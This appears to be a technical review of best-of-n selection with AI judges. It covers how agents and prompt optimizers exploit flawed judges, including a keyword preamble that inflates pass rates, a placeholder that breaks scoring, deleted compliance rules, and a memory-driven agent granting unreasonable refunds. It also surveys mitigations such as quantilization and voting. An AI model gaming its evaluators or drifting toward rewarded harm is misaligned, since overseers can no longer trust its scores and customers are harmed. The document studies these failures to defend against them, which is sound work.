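The most direct defence against false claims is checking them. Schlichtkrull repeated the document test after adding a sentence refuting the claim, a critical note about its source, or both. On average across the 19 models, the share of misleading documents that the models accepted fell from 89% to 39% with the refutation, 15% with the note and 5% with both. These are best-case figures, because the researcher supplied correct refutations. Schlichtkrull notes that automated fact-checking systems correctly verify only 60–65% of real claims. All the documents were misleading, so the test doesn't show how many honest ones the models would have rejected.

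Checking every claim in every draft would take a lot of time and resources. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) proposes using a limited budget for checks that could change which candidate wins. At the workshop, the claimed agreement to cancel the invoice is worth checking only if a draft that relies on it could be selected. Generating more drafts makes this more likely, but one message to the owner would settle the matter for all of them. The answer has to come directly from the owner, because a search of the inbox could return the same false claim.

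The claim about the sick child is harder to check. The firm can't confirm it from its records, and demanding medical evidence from someone who owes $4,800 would be unkind if the claim were true. The judge could instead favour actions that would be acceptable either way, such as the instalment offer, which would be reasonable whether the customer is a parent in difficulty or invented the child. The judge can choose this offer only if the generator proposes it, and drawing more drafts makes that more likely.

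## Reports from loops that select repeatedly

Many agents keep something from each decision, such as the winning letter, a note about what scored well, or improved instructions. A letter that the judge overrated can then influence later drafts, and the agent in effect searches more widely than the number of drafts at any one step suggests. The evidence comes from working systems and from experiments on self-improving loops, most of which select for accuracy or customers' ratings and few for ethics.

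### How the search adds up across decisions

*BOND* (2024) presents a way to train a model to imitate its own best-of-N winners. It shows that if the imitation is perfect, taking the best of N again is equivalent to taking the best of N² drafts from the original generator, and M rounds are equivalent to taking the best of N^M. Three rounds of four drafts are therefore equivalent to taking the best of 64. In the earlier worked example, where 1% of drafts are exploits that always win, the chance of carrying out an exploit would rise from 3.9% in the first round to 14.9% in the second and 47.4% in the third.

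An agent that only stores its winning letters imitates them less closely. Suppose it handles many cases in each round and writes a share s of its drafts by copying a random winner from the round before. If a share q of those winners were exploits, and 1% of the drafts it doesn't copy are exploits, the share of exploits among all new drafts is (1 − s) × 1% + s × q. While exploits are rare, choosing among n drafts multiplies this share by about n, so the exploits inherited from one round grow by a factor of about s × n in the next. The exploit rate soon levels off if s × n is below 1, but exploits spread until they are common if it is well above 1. The table shows the exploit rate per decision after it settles.

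| Drafts (n) | No copying | One draft in ten is a copy | Half the drafts are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 5.8% | 92% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 76% | almost 100% |

This assumes that a copied exploit still works on the judge and that nobody removes bad letters from the memory. If both hold, a number of drafts that is tolerable for an agent without a memory can be far too high for one that learns from its winning drafts.

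### Rewriting within one conversation

The simplest memory a loop can have is its own conversation history. In 2024 two groups described in-context reward hacking, in which a model that gets repeated feedback raises its score without any training while the quality of its work stalls or the work does harm. One group ran the essay experiment described earlier, in which human ratings fell in the last round while the judge's stayed high. Pan and colleagues also found that the gap between human and judge ratings widened when the writer and judge could both see three earlier rounds instead of one.

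They summarize the other study, by Alexander Pan and others, in which a model kept revising tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. The score didn't measure that harm. An ethics judge is meant to measure harm, but it can also miss some, for instance if its prompt mentions the customer but not the customer's clients.

### Storing what scored well

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task resembles a stored one, the agent's output usually resembles the stored output too, including its mistakes. They compared four rules for what three agents add to memory. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

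| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| What matches the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Filtering by a language model was much better than storing nothing for the health-records agent, made little difference for the network agent, and was worse than storing nothing for the driving agent. Filtering by the known answer was best for all three agents. The model's mistakes also reduced accuracy when it helped decide which records to delete. Deleting records with a poor history raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when the known answers defined "poor", but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when the language model did.

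A single overrated action can be enough to change an agent's behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested its safety every ten. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

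The researchers also gave seven models hand-written histories in which a harmful shortcut had earned good feedback. On average, the models took an unsafe action in 71.8% of these cases, and never did so without the histories. Telling them to treat the memories as references and decide independently reduced the rate to 51.4%. Since the researchers wrote the histories, these figures show how readily models follow a bad record, but not how often an agent would build one by itself. The ratings also came from users, who may like refunds because they receive the money. An ethics judge would have different weaknesses, though candidate C, which scored 8.8, would pass almost any threshold for storing a letter.

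An agent's memory can make it less safe even when nothing in the memory is harmful. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents in a simulated household stored experiences only from harmless tasks. Attacks on them soon succeeded more often, and no model returned to its original level of safety.

### Prompts that came to mimic the judge

An agent can also revise its own instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (September 2026) describes several months of running loops that do this in production, for contract analysis, legal compliance and code-quality assessment. An optimizer edits a prompt, the system runs with the new version, and the loop keeps the edit if the measured result is no worse.

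In one loop, a language model judged whether an agent's explanation of a contract problem matched a human reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms, and the explanation pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent's precision in finding defects did not change. Nothing in the earlier edits had pointed the optimizer to the terms.

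The workshop's agent could drift in the same way. If it revised its instructions to suit the ethics judge, it might add a line such as "mention the firm's staff and their wages". Letters like C would then make up more than one draft in fifty.

In two other cases, the loop exploited errors outside the judge's verdicts. One loop was tuning a code-quality judge to agree with experts when the optimizer replaced the judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's replies and silently recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. Because the experts' ratings were closer to a flat 3 than to the original judge's scattered scores, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the broken prompt. In the other, a data bug had labelled a contract without mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the loop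 counted this as a mistake, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Some agents also got perfect scores by finding the expected answers in their workspace.

### Fixed rules that overrule the judge

The system built in response to these failures uses fixed rules that a language model can't override. Software rejects any edit that adds more than one example, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. It normally also rejects edits that change more than two instructions. A language model then reviews the remaining edits and can reject them too. Finally, the software reruns the tests and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls. The system also includes test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

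The log records 13 rejections or reversals over about 50 rounds. In six of them, the reviewing model had approved an edit that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three edits contained instructions for the agent to read files or run commands, two added too many examples, one was the placeholder, and one involved an impossible test case.

These rules seem better at stopping crude failures than persuasive ones. The mimicked phrasing is not among the 13 events. A rule that undoes edits when the pass rate falls would have kept that edit, because the pass rate rose. The log also lists the placeholder as a rejection, although the paper elsewhere attributes its discovery to a human audit.

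Wahi, who also wrote this case report, points out that limits on each edit don't limit the total either. Two changes per round allow 100 in 50 rounds. The optimizer also gets up to three attempts to pass the reviewing model's check and keeps the earlier objections in memory, so an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better or may only be more likely to pass the check.

### What one system's record can establish

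A case report can show that a failure is possible in real use and how it happened. The phrasing case does this well because the developers measured the agent's precision separately from the score the optimizer was raising. It is good evidence that a prompt can come to suit a judge without anyone intending it.

The report can't show how often this happens, because it lists failures that came up during other work. Its results come from single runs with models from one family, on test suites of 9 to 100 cases. It also can't show how much the fixed rules helped, since there was no comparison loop without them. No rule was triggered on the largest suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the cases the optimizer could see and by 10.5 points (two cases) on the 19 it could not.

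Its advice on improving judges is based on similarly small numbers. Four attempts to improve the code-quality judge's scoring guide did not help, but making the judge explain itself before scoring raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is a gain of five code directories out of 54, and a model rather than a person had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54.

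A judge prompt tuned on 15 of these directories agreed with the reference ratings 80% of the time on those 15 but only 51.9% of the time on all 54, which implies about 41% agreement on the other 39. Part of the gap may come from the different sources of the ratings, and the optimizer's curse could explain some of it even without any exploit.

### The winner's curse over a whole run

Hu and Tang measured this effect in a controlled study in October 2026. In each generation, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a fixed set of selection items. The tasks were sorting questions or bank customers' messages into categories and solving school maths problems. After 20 generations, they compared the final score with accuracy on 600 held-out items. They had set out their hypotheses before the main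 runs and repeated each setting eight times.

With 16 selection items, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, compared with only 1 to 5 points with 256 items. This overestimate had built up over many choices on the same items. The loops could still improve held-out accuracy. On the question-sorting task, the smaller of two models gained 13.7 points with 16 items and 24.2 with 256. On the maths task, more items brought no clear benefit.

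Reported progress was least reliable when little room for improvement remained. The researchers restarted GEPA, a published prompt optimizer, from its own best programs. With 16 items, the reported gain was 25 points on both tasks they tried, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

One earlier study supports using a stricter rule for accepting changes. Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, let small models revise their prompts using 40 test items and planted one edit that was known to help. Under the greedy rule, which accepts any change that raises the score, 30% to 42% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. Shawn's stricter test, which keeps comparing the old and new prompts on the same items until the evidence is strong enough, accepted only the planted edit.

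Stricter acceptance rules did not beat greedy acceptance over the full length of Hu and Tang's runs. With 16 items, a rule that used results from pilot runs to judge each gain ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, and a rule that required a second confirmation ended 1.6 points below. Both differences could be due to chance. On the question-sorting task, the loop missed most of the available gain when it used a conventional significance test. The main runs didn't include Shawn's test, which accepts a change only if it has at least eight more wins than losses. A change would rarely reach that margin with 16 items.

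The two studies may differ because Shawn planted one large improvement among mostly useless edits, which suits a strict rule. Hu and Tang also suggest that greedy acceptance partly corrects itself. A version that won by luck has an inflated score, and later versions must beat that score on the same items, so they are less likely to win by luck. The same mechanism could keep a lucky version in place after a better one comes along. Their experiments did not isolate this effect.

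### More test items do not correct a biased judge

Hu and Tang's scores came from known correct answers, so the errors came mostly from chance in which items the loop used. Using more items reduces that kind of error but not a judge's systematic error. If a judge overrates a certain preamble in every explanation, testing the preamble on 1,000 cases instead of 16 only measures the inflated pass rate more precisely.

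This also limits a remedy from the same study. Scoring the starting and current instructions on just 64 items that the loop never used removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. With an ethics judge, someone other than that judge would have to score those items. Wahi notes that new cases scored by the same judge can reveal that a prompt has memorized old cases but can miss a shortcut that works on every case.

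Repeated selection can even reduce exploitation if the score is hard to exploit. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a loop that rewrote a research agent's code for eight days. The loop kept a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions did better on data hidden from the agent, and it accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. On a separate family of programming tasks, the agent's rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent designed by engineers at the company that ran the test. The company was testing its own system, and the rates come from one run. The hidden scores measured performance on technical tasks, and there is no equally direct measure for ethics.

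At the workshop, the nearest equivalent would be for the owner to compare each winning letter with the accounts and decide whether the agent may store it. Each decision produces at most one winning letter, so this takes much less time than reading every draft. The agent could still send candidate C once, but it would not use it as a model for the next letter.

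## Trials of limits on the search

Checking a winning letter before the agent stores it prevents a mistake from spreading, but the agent has already sent the letter. A designer can also limit how strongly each decision favours high scores. The agent can write fewer drafts, choose less strictly among them, lower the scores of doubtful ones or stop at the first acceptable one. Support for these limits comes mostly from proofs and from experiments on chatbot answers and maths problems, none of which used an ethics judge.

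Most of the examples below use the earlier worked case, in which one draft in 100 is an exploit. An exploit outscores every ordinary draft but has a quality of −3, whereas ordinary drafts average 0.

### A cap on the number of drafts

The simplest limit is a cap on n, which a designer can set with a pilot study. The generator writes a large pool of drafts for a typical case, the judge scores them, and people rate the drafts without seeing the scores. The same pool can be used to test every n. For each n, the winner's true quality is estimated by averaging the ratings with the weight n × uⁿ⁻¹ given earlier, where u is the draft's rank by score, scaled from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest).

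Khalaf and colleagues automate this with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which finds the n at which the average stops rising. It assumes that the curve turns only once, which may not hold for every judge, so plotting the whole curve would be safer.

The pilot needs many ratings near the top of the pool because, with 64 drafts per decision, the top-scoring 5% of the pool gets 96% of the weight. A small pool, like a small audit, may contain no exploits, and the pilot's recommended n would then be the largest one tested.

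The right cap also depends on the situation. Huang and colleagues proved a limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of a better agent. Without its constants and a logarithm, it is

C/n + ε√n

Here ε is the judge's root-mean-square error on the generator's drafts, and C measures how rare good drafts are. If one draft in ten is good and the better agent picks among the good ones at random, C is 10. As n grows, the first term falls because the agent is more likely to have a good draft to choose, and the second rises because the agent is more likely to choose an overrated one. The best n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so it becomes four times as large if good drafts are eight times as rare or ε is one eighth as large.

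Both quantities vary from case to case, and the agent can't observe either. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins for a particular prompt. In the earlier example, the generator writes exploits in only one situation out of 20. A pilot that pooled all the situations would recommend no cap, even though the best cap in that one situation is a single draft. A designer could run a separate pilot for each kind of case, such as customers who dispute the invoice, but would need many more ratings.

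If half of the generator's drafts already exploit the judge, even a cap of one draft lets an exploit through half the time. A pilot's results also go out of date when the developer retrains the generator on the judge's scores, because exploits may then be far more common than they were in the pool.

### A random choice from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit called quantilization. The agent ranks the possible actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes, as an example of the problem, a system that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

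Quantilization limits expected harm to 1/q times what it would be without selection. If q is 10%, each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before and all other actions become impossible, so expected harm can be at most ten times as large. This limit holds for any judge, even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful.

The table applies this to the worked case, assuming a very large pool of drafts.

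| Fraction kept (q) | Limit on harm, compared with no selection | Chance of carrying out an exploit | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 4 times | 4% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 10 times | 10% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 20 times | 20% | 0.62 |
| 2% | 50 times | 50% | −0.56 |
| 1% | 100 times | 100% | −3.00 |

The exploit rate reaches the limit in every row because all the exploits are in the top fraction. A judge that was harder to fool would do better.

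Best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q, but quantilization's guarantee doesn't weaken as more drafts are added. With 64 drafts, taking the top one leads to an exploit 47% of the time, while picking one at random from the top 16 does so 4% of the time. Best-of-four is about as safe, at 3.9%, but its average quality is only 0.58, because sometimes all four drafts are mediocre. Quantilization's extra quality therefore requires 60 more drafts and judgements per decision.

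*Embedded Agency* notes that it is difficult to find a distribution of actions safe enough to start from, and to choose what fraction of the top actions to keep. Reducing the fraction seems to improve results until they fail, possibly suddenly. In the table, average quality rises until the agent keeps about the top 12%, then falls by more than three points between 5% and 1%.

The guarantee also weakens over a long task. An agent that picks at random from the top quarter of its drafts at each of 30 steps has a 71% chance of at least one exploit, compared with 26% if it sends its first drafts. Some harms take several steps, such as three mild letters that together amount to harassment. Quantilizing each step could make a particular sequence of three letters up to 4³ = 64 times as likely. Quantilizing complete plans would keep the limit at four times, but the agent would have to plan all its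 letters before seeing any replies.

*When to use quantilization* concludes that quantilization is best when there is a "sweet-spot" of actions that are much better than the generator's average and that it still writes fairly often. Otherwise, plain imitation of the starting distribution is usually better. The instalment offer could be one of these actions, since it is an ordinary suggestion and better than most letters. If nearly all the letters were equally good, selecting among them would add risk for little benefit.

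*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a variant that picks at random among all options above a score threshold. In its example, a robot looks for places with high reward, but a fault inflates the reward in the shower. If many other places are truly rewarding, a random choice among the high-scoring places will probably avoid the shower. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the robot's average loss gets close to zero when only a small fraction of places have false rewards. Armstrong's suggestion of choosing at random among acceptable worlds similarly relies on misleading options being rare.

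### Judging the rules by win rate

Sriraman and Block derived almost the same rule in a different way. Their agent draws N responses and returns a random one from the top N/M, which is quantilization with q = 1/M. Their win rate compares the chosen response with an unselected one from the same generator, and they measure the judge's error by how often it ranks two ordinary responses in the wrong order.

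Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal by this standard, but the possible loss from the judge's mistakes grows roughly in proportion to n. In Sriraman and Block's variant, this loss is proportional to M instead, so drawing more responses doesn't increase it. The variant removes reward hacking in this sense, though it can still select responses the judge overrates. Sriraman and Block note that a designer still has to choose M, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more common.

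Win rate doesn't measure how bad a loss is, so it can be high even when average quality is negative. In the worked case, the win rate peaks at about ten drafts, where the chosen action beats an unselected draft about 73% of the time. If each exploit had a quality of −30 instead of −3, the win rate would hardly change, but average quality would be −1.9 with ten drafts. Average quality would peak at two drafts and would still be negative there.

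Sriraman and Block point out in their proof that earlier arguments against best-of-n relied on rare responses with extreme rewards, which hardly affect win rate. At the workshop, a ruinous letter is such a response, so a high win rate isn't enough to show that a value of n is safe.

### A draw weighted by score

Soft best-of-n uses every score, not just the ranking. It selects draft i with probability

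e^(λsᵢ) / (e^(λs₁) + … + e^(λsₙ))

Here s is a draft's score and λ controls how strongly the agent favors higher scores. At λ = 0 every draft is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. The table applies the rule to the workshop's four letters, whose scores were 7.5, 8.1, 8.8 and 2.5.

| λ | A, reminder | B, instalments | C, false threat | D, telling clients | Average true quality |
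|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 26% | 31% | 38% | 6% | 5.5 |
| 1 | 15% | 28% | 56% | 0.1% | 4.7 |
| 3 | 2% | 11% | 88% | almost 0% | 2.8 |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.0 |

The best λ is about 0.3. A little selection helps because it nearly eliminates D, but more selection mostly favours C. Khalaf and colleagues proved that at the best λ, score and true quality are uncorrelated among the drafts the agent would select, so further selection on the score brings no improvement. Even at this setting, the agent sends the false threat 38% of the time, because soft selection doesn't correct the judge's flaws.

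Khalaf and colleagues tested the rule on 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the scores match true quality except in the top few percent, where higher scores meant lower quality. When this reversal affected only the top 5%, the best soft setting gave about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. With trained reward models, the right λ reached peak quality and avoided the later decline.

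HedgeTune's main limitation, which Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge, is that it needs true quality ratings to find λ. They suggest that a language model or a more expensive reward model could supply these ratings, but either might share an ethics judge's bias toward caring threats. In Khattar and colleagues' robot trials, the best setting differed for each kind of judge error.

Soft selection can also be much less protective than quantilization if the judge gives exploits very high scores. Suppose that in the worked case each exploit scores 6, about four standard deviations above the average ordinary draft, and the agent has a very large number of drafts. Keeping the exploit rate at 4% then requires a λ so low that average quality is only 0.12, compared with 0.76 for a random choice from the top quarter. Replacing the scores with percentile ranks, as HedgeTune does during its calibration,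 raises average quality to about 0.5, because the size of an exploit's lead no longer matters.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing a random number of drafts, one plus a number from a Poisson distribution, and taking the highest-scoring one. This method comes very close to the theoretically best trade-off between score and KL divergence. But in the worked case, with an average of nine drafts, it carries out an exploit 8.6% of the time, the same rate as with exactly nine.

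### Marking down doubtful drafts

Pessimistic rules discount a high score when there is reason to doubt it. Huang and colleagues' version sets a cutoff for the whole set of drafts and gives each draft above it a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. The agent then goes through the drafts, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. If one draft exceeds the cutoff by twice as much as another, the agent is twice as likely to accept it. Soft best-of-n increases the probability exponentially with the score, so extreme scores affect its choice much more.

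The setting that controls the cutoff is separate from the number of drafts, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. With the best setting, the limit on the possible shortfall is also lower than for best-of-n, because it shrinks in proportion to the judge's typical error ε rather than to ε^(2/3). If ε falls to one eighth of its value, the limit falls to one eighth with the pessimistic rule but only to one quarter with best-of-n.

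The pessimistic rule had a smaller advantage in the experiments. Huang and colleagues used up to 8,192 responses per question and chose the best setting for the rule. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 5.6% compared with an unselected answer, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the best reward model for that test, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The pessimistic rule is therefore most useful with a poor judge, although a designer may not know that the judge is poor.

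Yu and colleagues instead adjust each answer's score. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal response to ordinary answers. If the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those the network trained on, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the score. They trained the network only on answers to school maths problems and tested the adjustment on three sets of problems. The table shows accuracy with 512 answers per question.

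| Test | Score only | Score minus penalty | Lowest penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder maths | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. The extra computation is modest, because the penalty takes about as much work to compute as the score.

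On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked better. The penalty helped partly because ordinary answers were safer than the ones the reward model scored highest. At the workshop, picking the most familiar letter would mean sending a typical one, which is safe only if the generator's typical letters are decent.

A familiarity penalty would probably not eliminate candidate C. The threat has the layout and tone of an ordinary business letter, and if the generator writes one in every fifty drafts, the small network may well have trained on several. The penalty could instead lower the score of an unusually generous offer. Training a more accurate network might not help. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the networks that predicted most accurately were slightly worse at selection, apparently because they also predicted unfamiliar answers well.

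Designers can't see the internal responses of many commercial models, so they would need another measure of doubt when using one as an ethics judge. They could have the judge score each letter several times and subtract the spread. Suppose the scores vary by 0.3 for the reminder and the instalment offer but by 1.5 for the threat. The adjusted scores are then 7.2 for the reminder, 7.8 for the instalment offer and 7.3 for the threat, so the instalment offer is chosen. If the judge gives the threat a similarly high score every time, the spread is small and the threat is still chosen.

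### Stopping at an acceptable draft

Best-of-n always returns one of its drafts, even if all of them are bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that this problem gets worse as the number of drafts (N) grows. In their baseline, the reward model approved more than twice as many unacceptable responses at N = 32 as at N = 1.

One proposed remedy changes how people label the training data. Labellers can reject all the responses they are shown instead of always choosing one. The reward model then learns to score a response above zero if people would prefer it to no response, and below zero otherwise. The agent samples responses in small batches and stops when one passes a threshold. If none does, it can refuse to answer or ask a person. With strict settings, this method reduced false acceptances by 70% compared with best-of-n. Settings chosen for speed made generation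 more than 22% faster. Both results come from a test on the sentiment of film reviews, where acceptability is much easier to define than in ethics.

Accepting the first draft above a fixed threshold is closely related to quantilization. If a quarter of drafts pass, the accepted draft is a random one from the top quarter. Average quality and the exploit rate are the same as in the quantilization table, but the agent needs only four drafts on average instead of a large pool.

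However, redrafting until the judge approves is still a search. If exploits always pass, the chance that the accepted draft is an exploit is 1% times the average number of drafts, which corresponds to n here. If a customer's case is so difficult that only 2% of ordinary drafts pass, the agent needs about 34 drafts on average, and about 34% of its accepted drafts are exploits.

Limiting the number of attempts prevents most of this harm. If the agent asks the owner after five rejected drafts, it carries out an exploit in 4.7% of these difficult cases, sends an ordinary letter in 9%, and asks the owner in the other 86%. In an easy situation where 80% of ordinary drafts pass, an agent following the same rule carries out an exploit 1.2% of the time and almost never asks the owner. With best-of-five, the agent carries out an exploit 4.9% of the time in both situations. The rule adjusts to the difficulty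 of a case without anyone measuring it, but it leaves most difficult cases to the owner.

### Requiring more approvals

In 2026, Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a stricter form of redrafting. Several copies of a model vote on each output, and the generator tries again until enough of them approve. If a share b of outputs is bad, and the panel approves a bad output with probability P_bad and a good one with probability P_good, the share of accepted outputs that are bad is

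b × P_bad / (b × P_bad + (1 − b) × P_good)

In one test, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem, and the model gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 attempts. Requiring four approvals out of six reduced the failure rate to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of one unchecked output. In the other test, a customer-service bot revealed a password in 11 of 50 attempts (22%), and the same rule reduced this to 3.2%.

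The formula treats all bad outputs as equally easy to reject, so it predicted only 2.2% for the password test. Watts and Sokol also estimated 4.2% by giving each sampled output its own approval rate. On the maths problem, allowing for these differences raised the estimated cost of each tenfold cut in failures from 3.8 times to 9.9 times the cost of an unchecked output.

They proved that failures can become arbitrarily rare as the number of votes grows, provided the output with the highest approval rate is safe. They say nobody can fully guarantee that this output is safe when there are so many possible outputs. At the workshop, the condition fails if the judge approves a caring threat more often than any honest letter.

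Suppose 79% of the workshop's draft letters are honest, 20% are plainly bad and 1% are exploits. Each vote has an 80% chance of approving an honest draft, a 20% chance of approving a plainly bad one and a 95% chance of approving an exploit, and votes on the same draft are independent. The agent redrafts until every vote on a draft is an approval.

| Votes, all of which must approve | Plainly bad, among accepted | Exploits, among accepted | Drafts needed on average |
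|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.0% | 1 |
| 1 | 5.9% | 1.4% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 2.1% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.9% | 3.8 |
| 10 | almost 0% | 6.6% | 11 |
| 20 | almost 0% | 28% | 79 |

The first few votes make the agent much safer, because plainly bad letters were the main danger. After three votes, each extra vote rejects more honest letters than exploits, and the total share of bad letters rises. A test set containing only plainly bad letters would show steady improvement up to 20 votes.

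If a vote approved exploits 70% of the time instead of 95%, ten votes would reduce their share to 0.3%. So whether the judge rejects most exploits matters less than whether it approves them less often than honest letters. Watts and Sokol estimated approval rates from at most 100 outputs, too few to reveal a letter that occurs once in 10,000 drafts and nearly always passes. Copies of one judge may also make the same mistakes, like the panels described earlier, and then extra votes would have less effect than in the table.

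### What each limit assumes

The limits depend on different facts about the generator and the judge, so a designer has to check different things before relying on them.

| Limit | What it assumes about the generator | What it assumes about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on n | Exploits are as rare in use as in the pilot | It makes the same kinds of mistakes in use as in the pilot |
| Random choice from the top fraction q | 1/q times the harm from its unselected drafts is tolerable | Enough of its high-scoring drafts are good; its errors can be any size |
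| Soft best-of-n | Its drafts resemble those used to choose λ | Exploits don't score far above honest drafts, unless the software uses ranks |
| Huang and colleagues' pessimistic rule | It writes good drafts often enough | Its average squared error on the generator's drafts is small |
| Penalty for unfamiliar drafts | Its typical drafts are decent | Its worst mistakes are on unfamiliar drafts |
| First acceptable draft, with a limit on attempts | It usually writes an acceptable draft within the limit | Honest drafts pass the threshold often enough |
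| Repeated votes with redrafting | It regularly writes the safe drafts that the judge approves most | It approves some safe draft more often than any bad one, and its votes are not all copies of one mistake |
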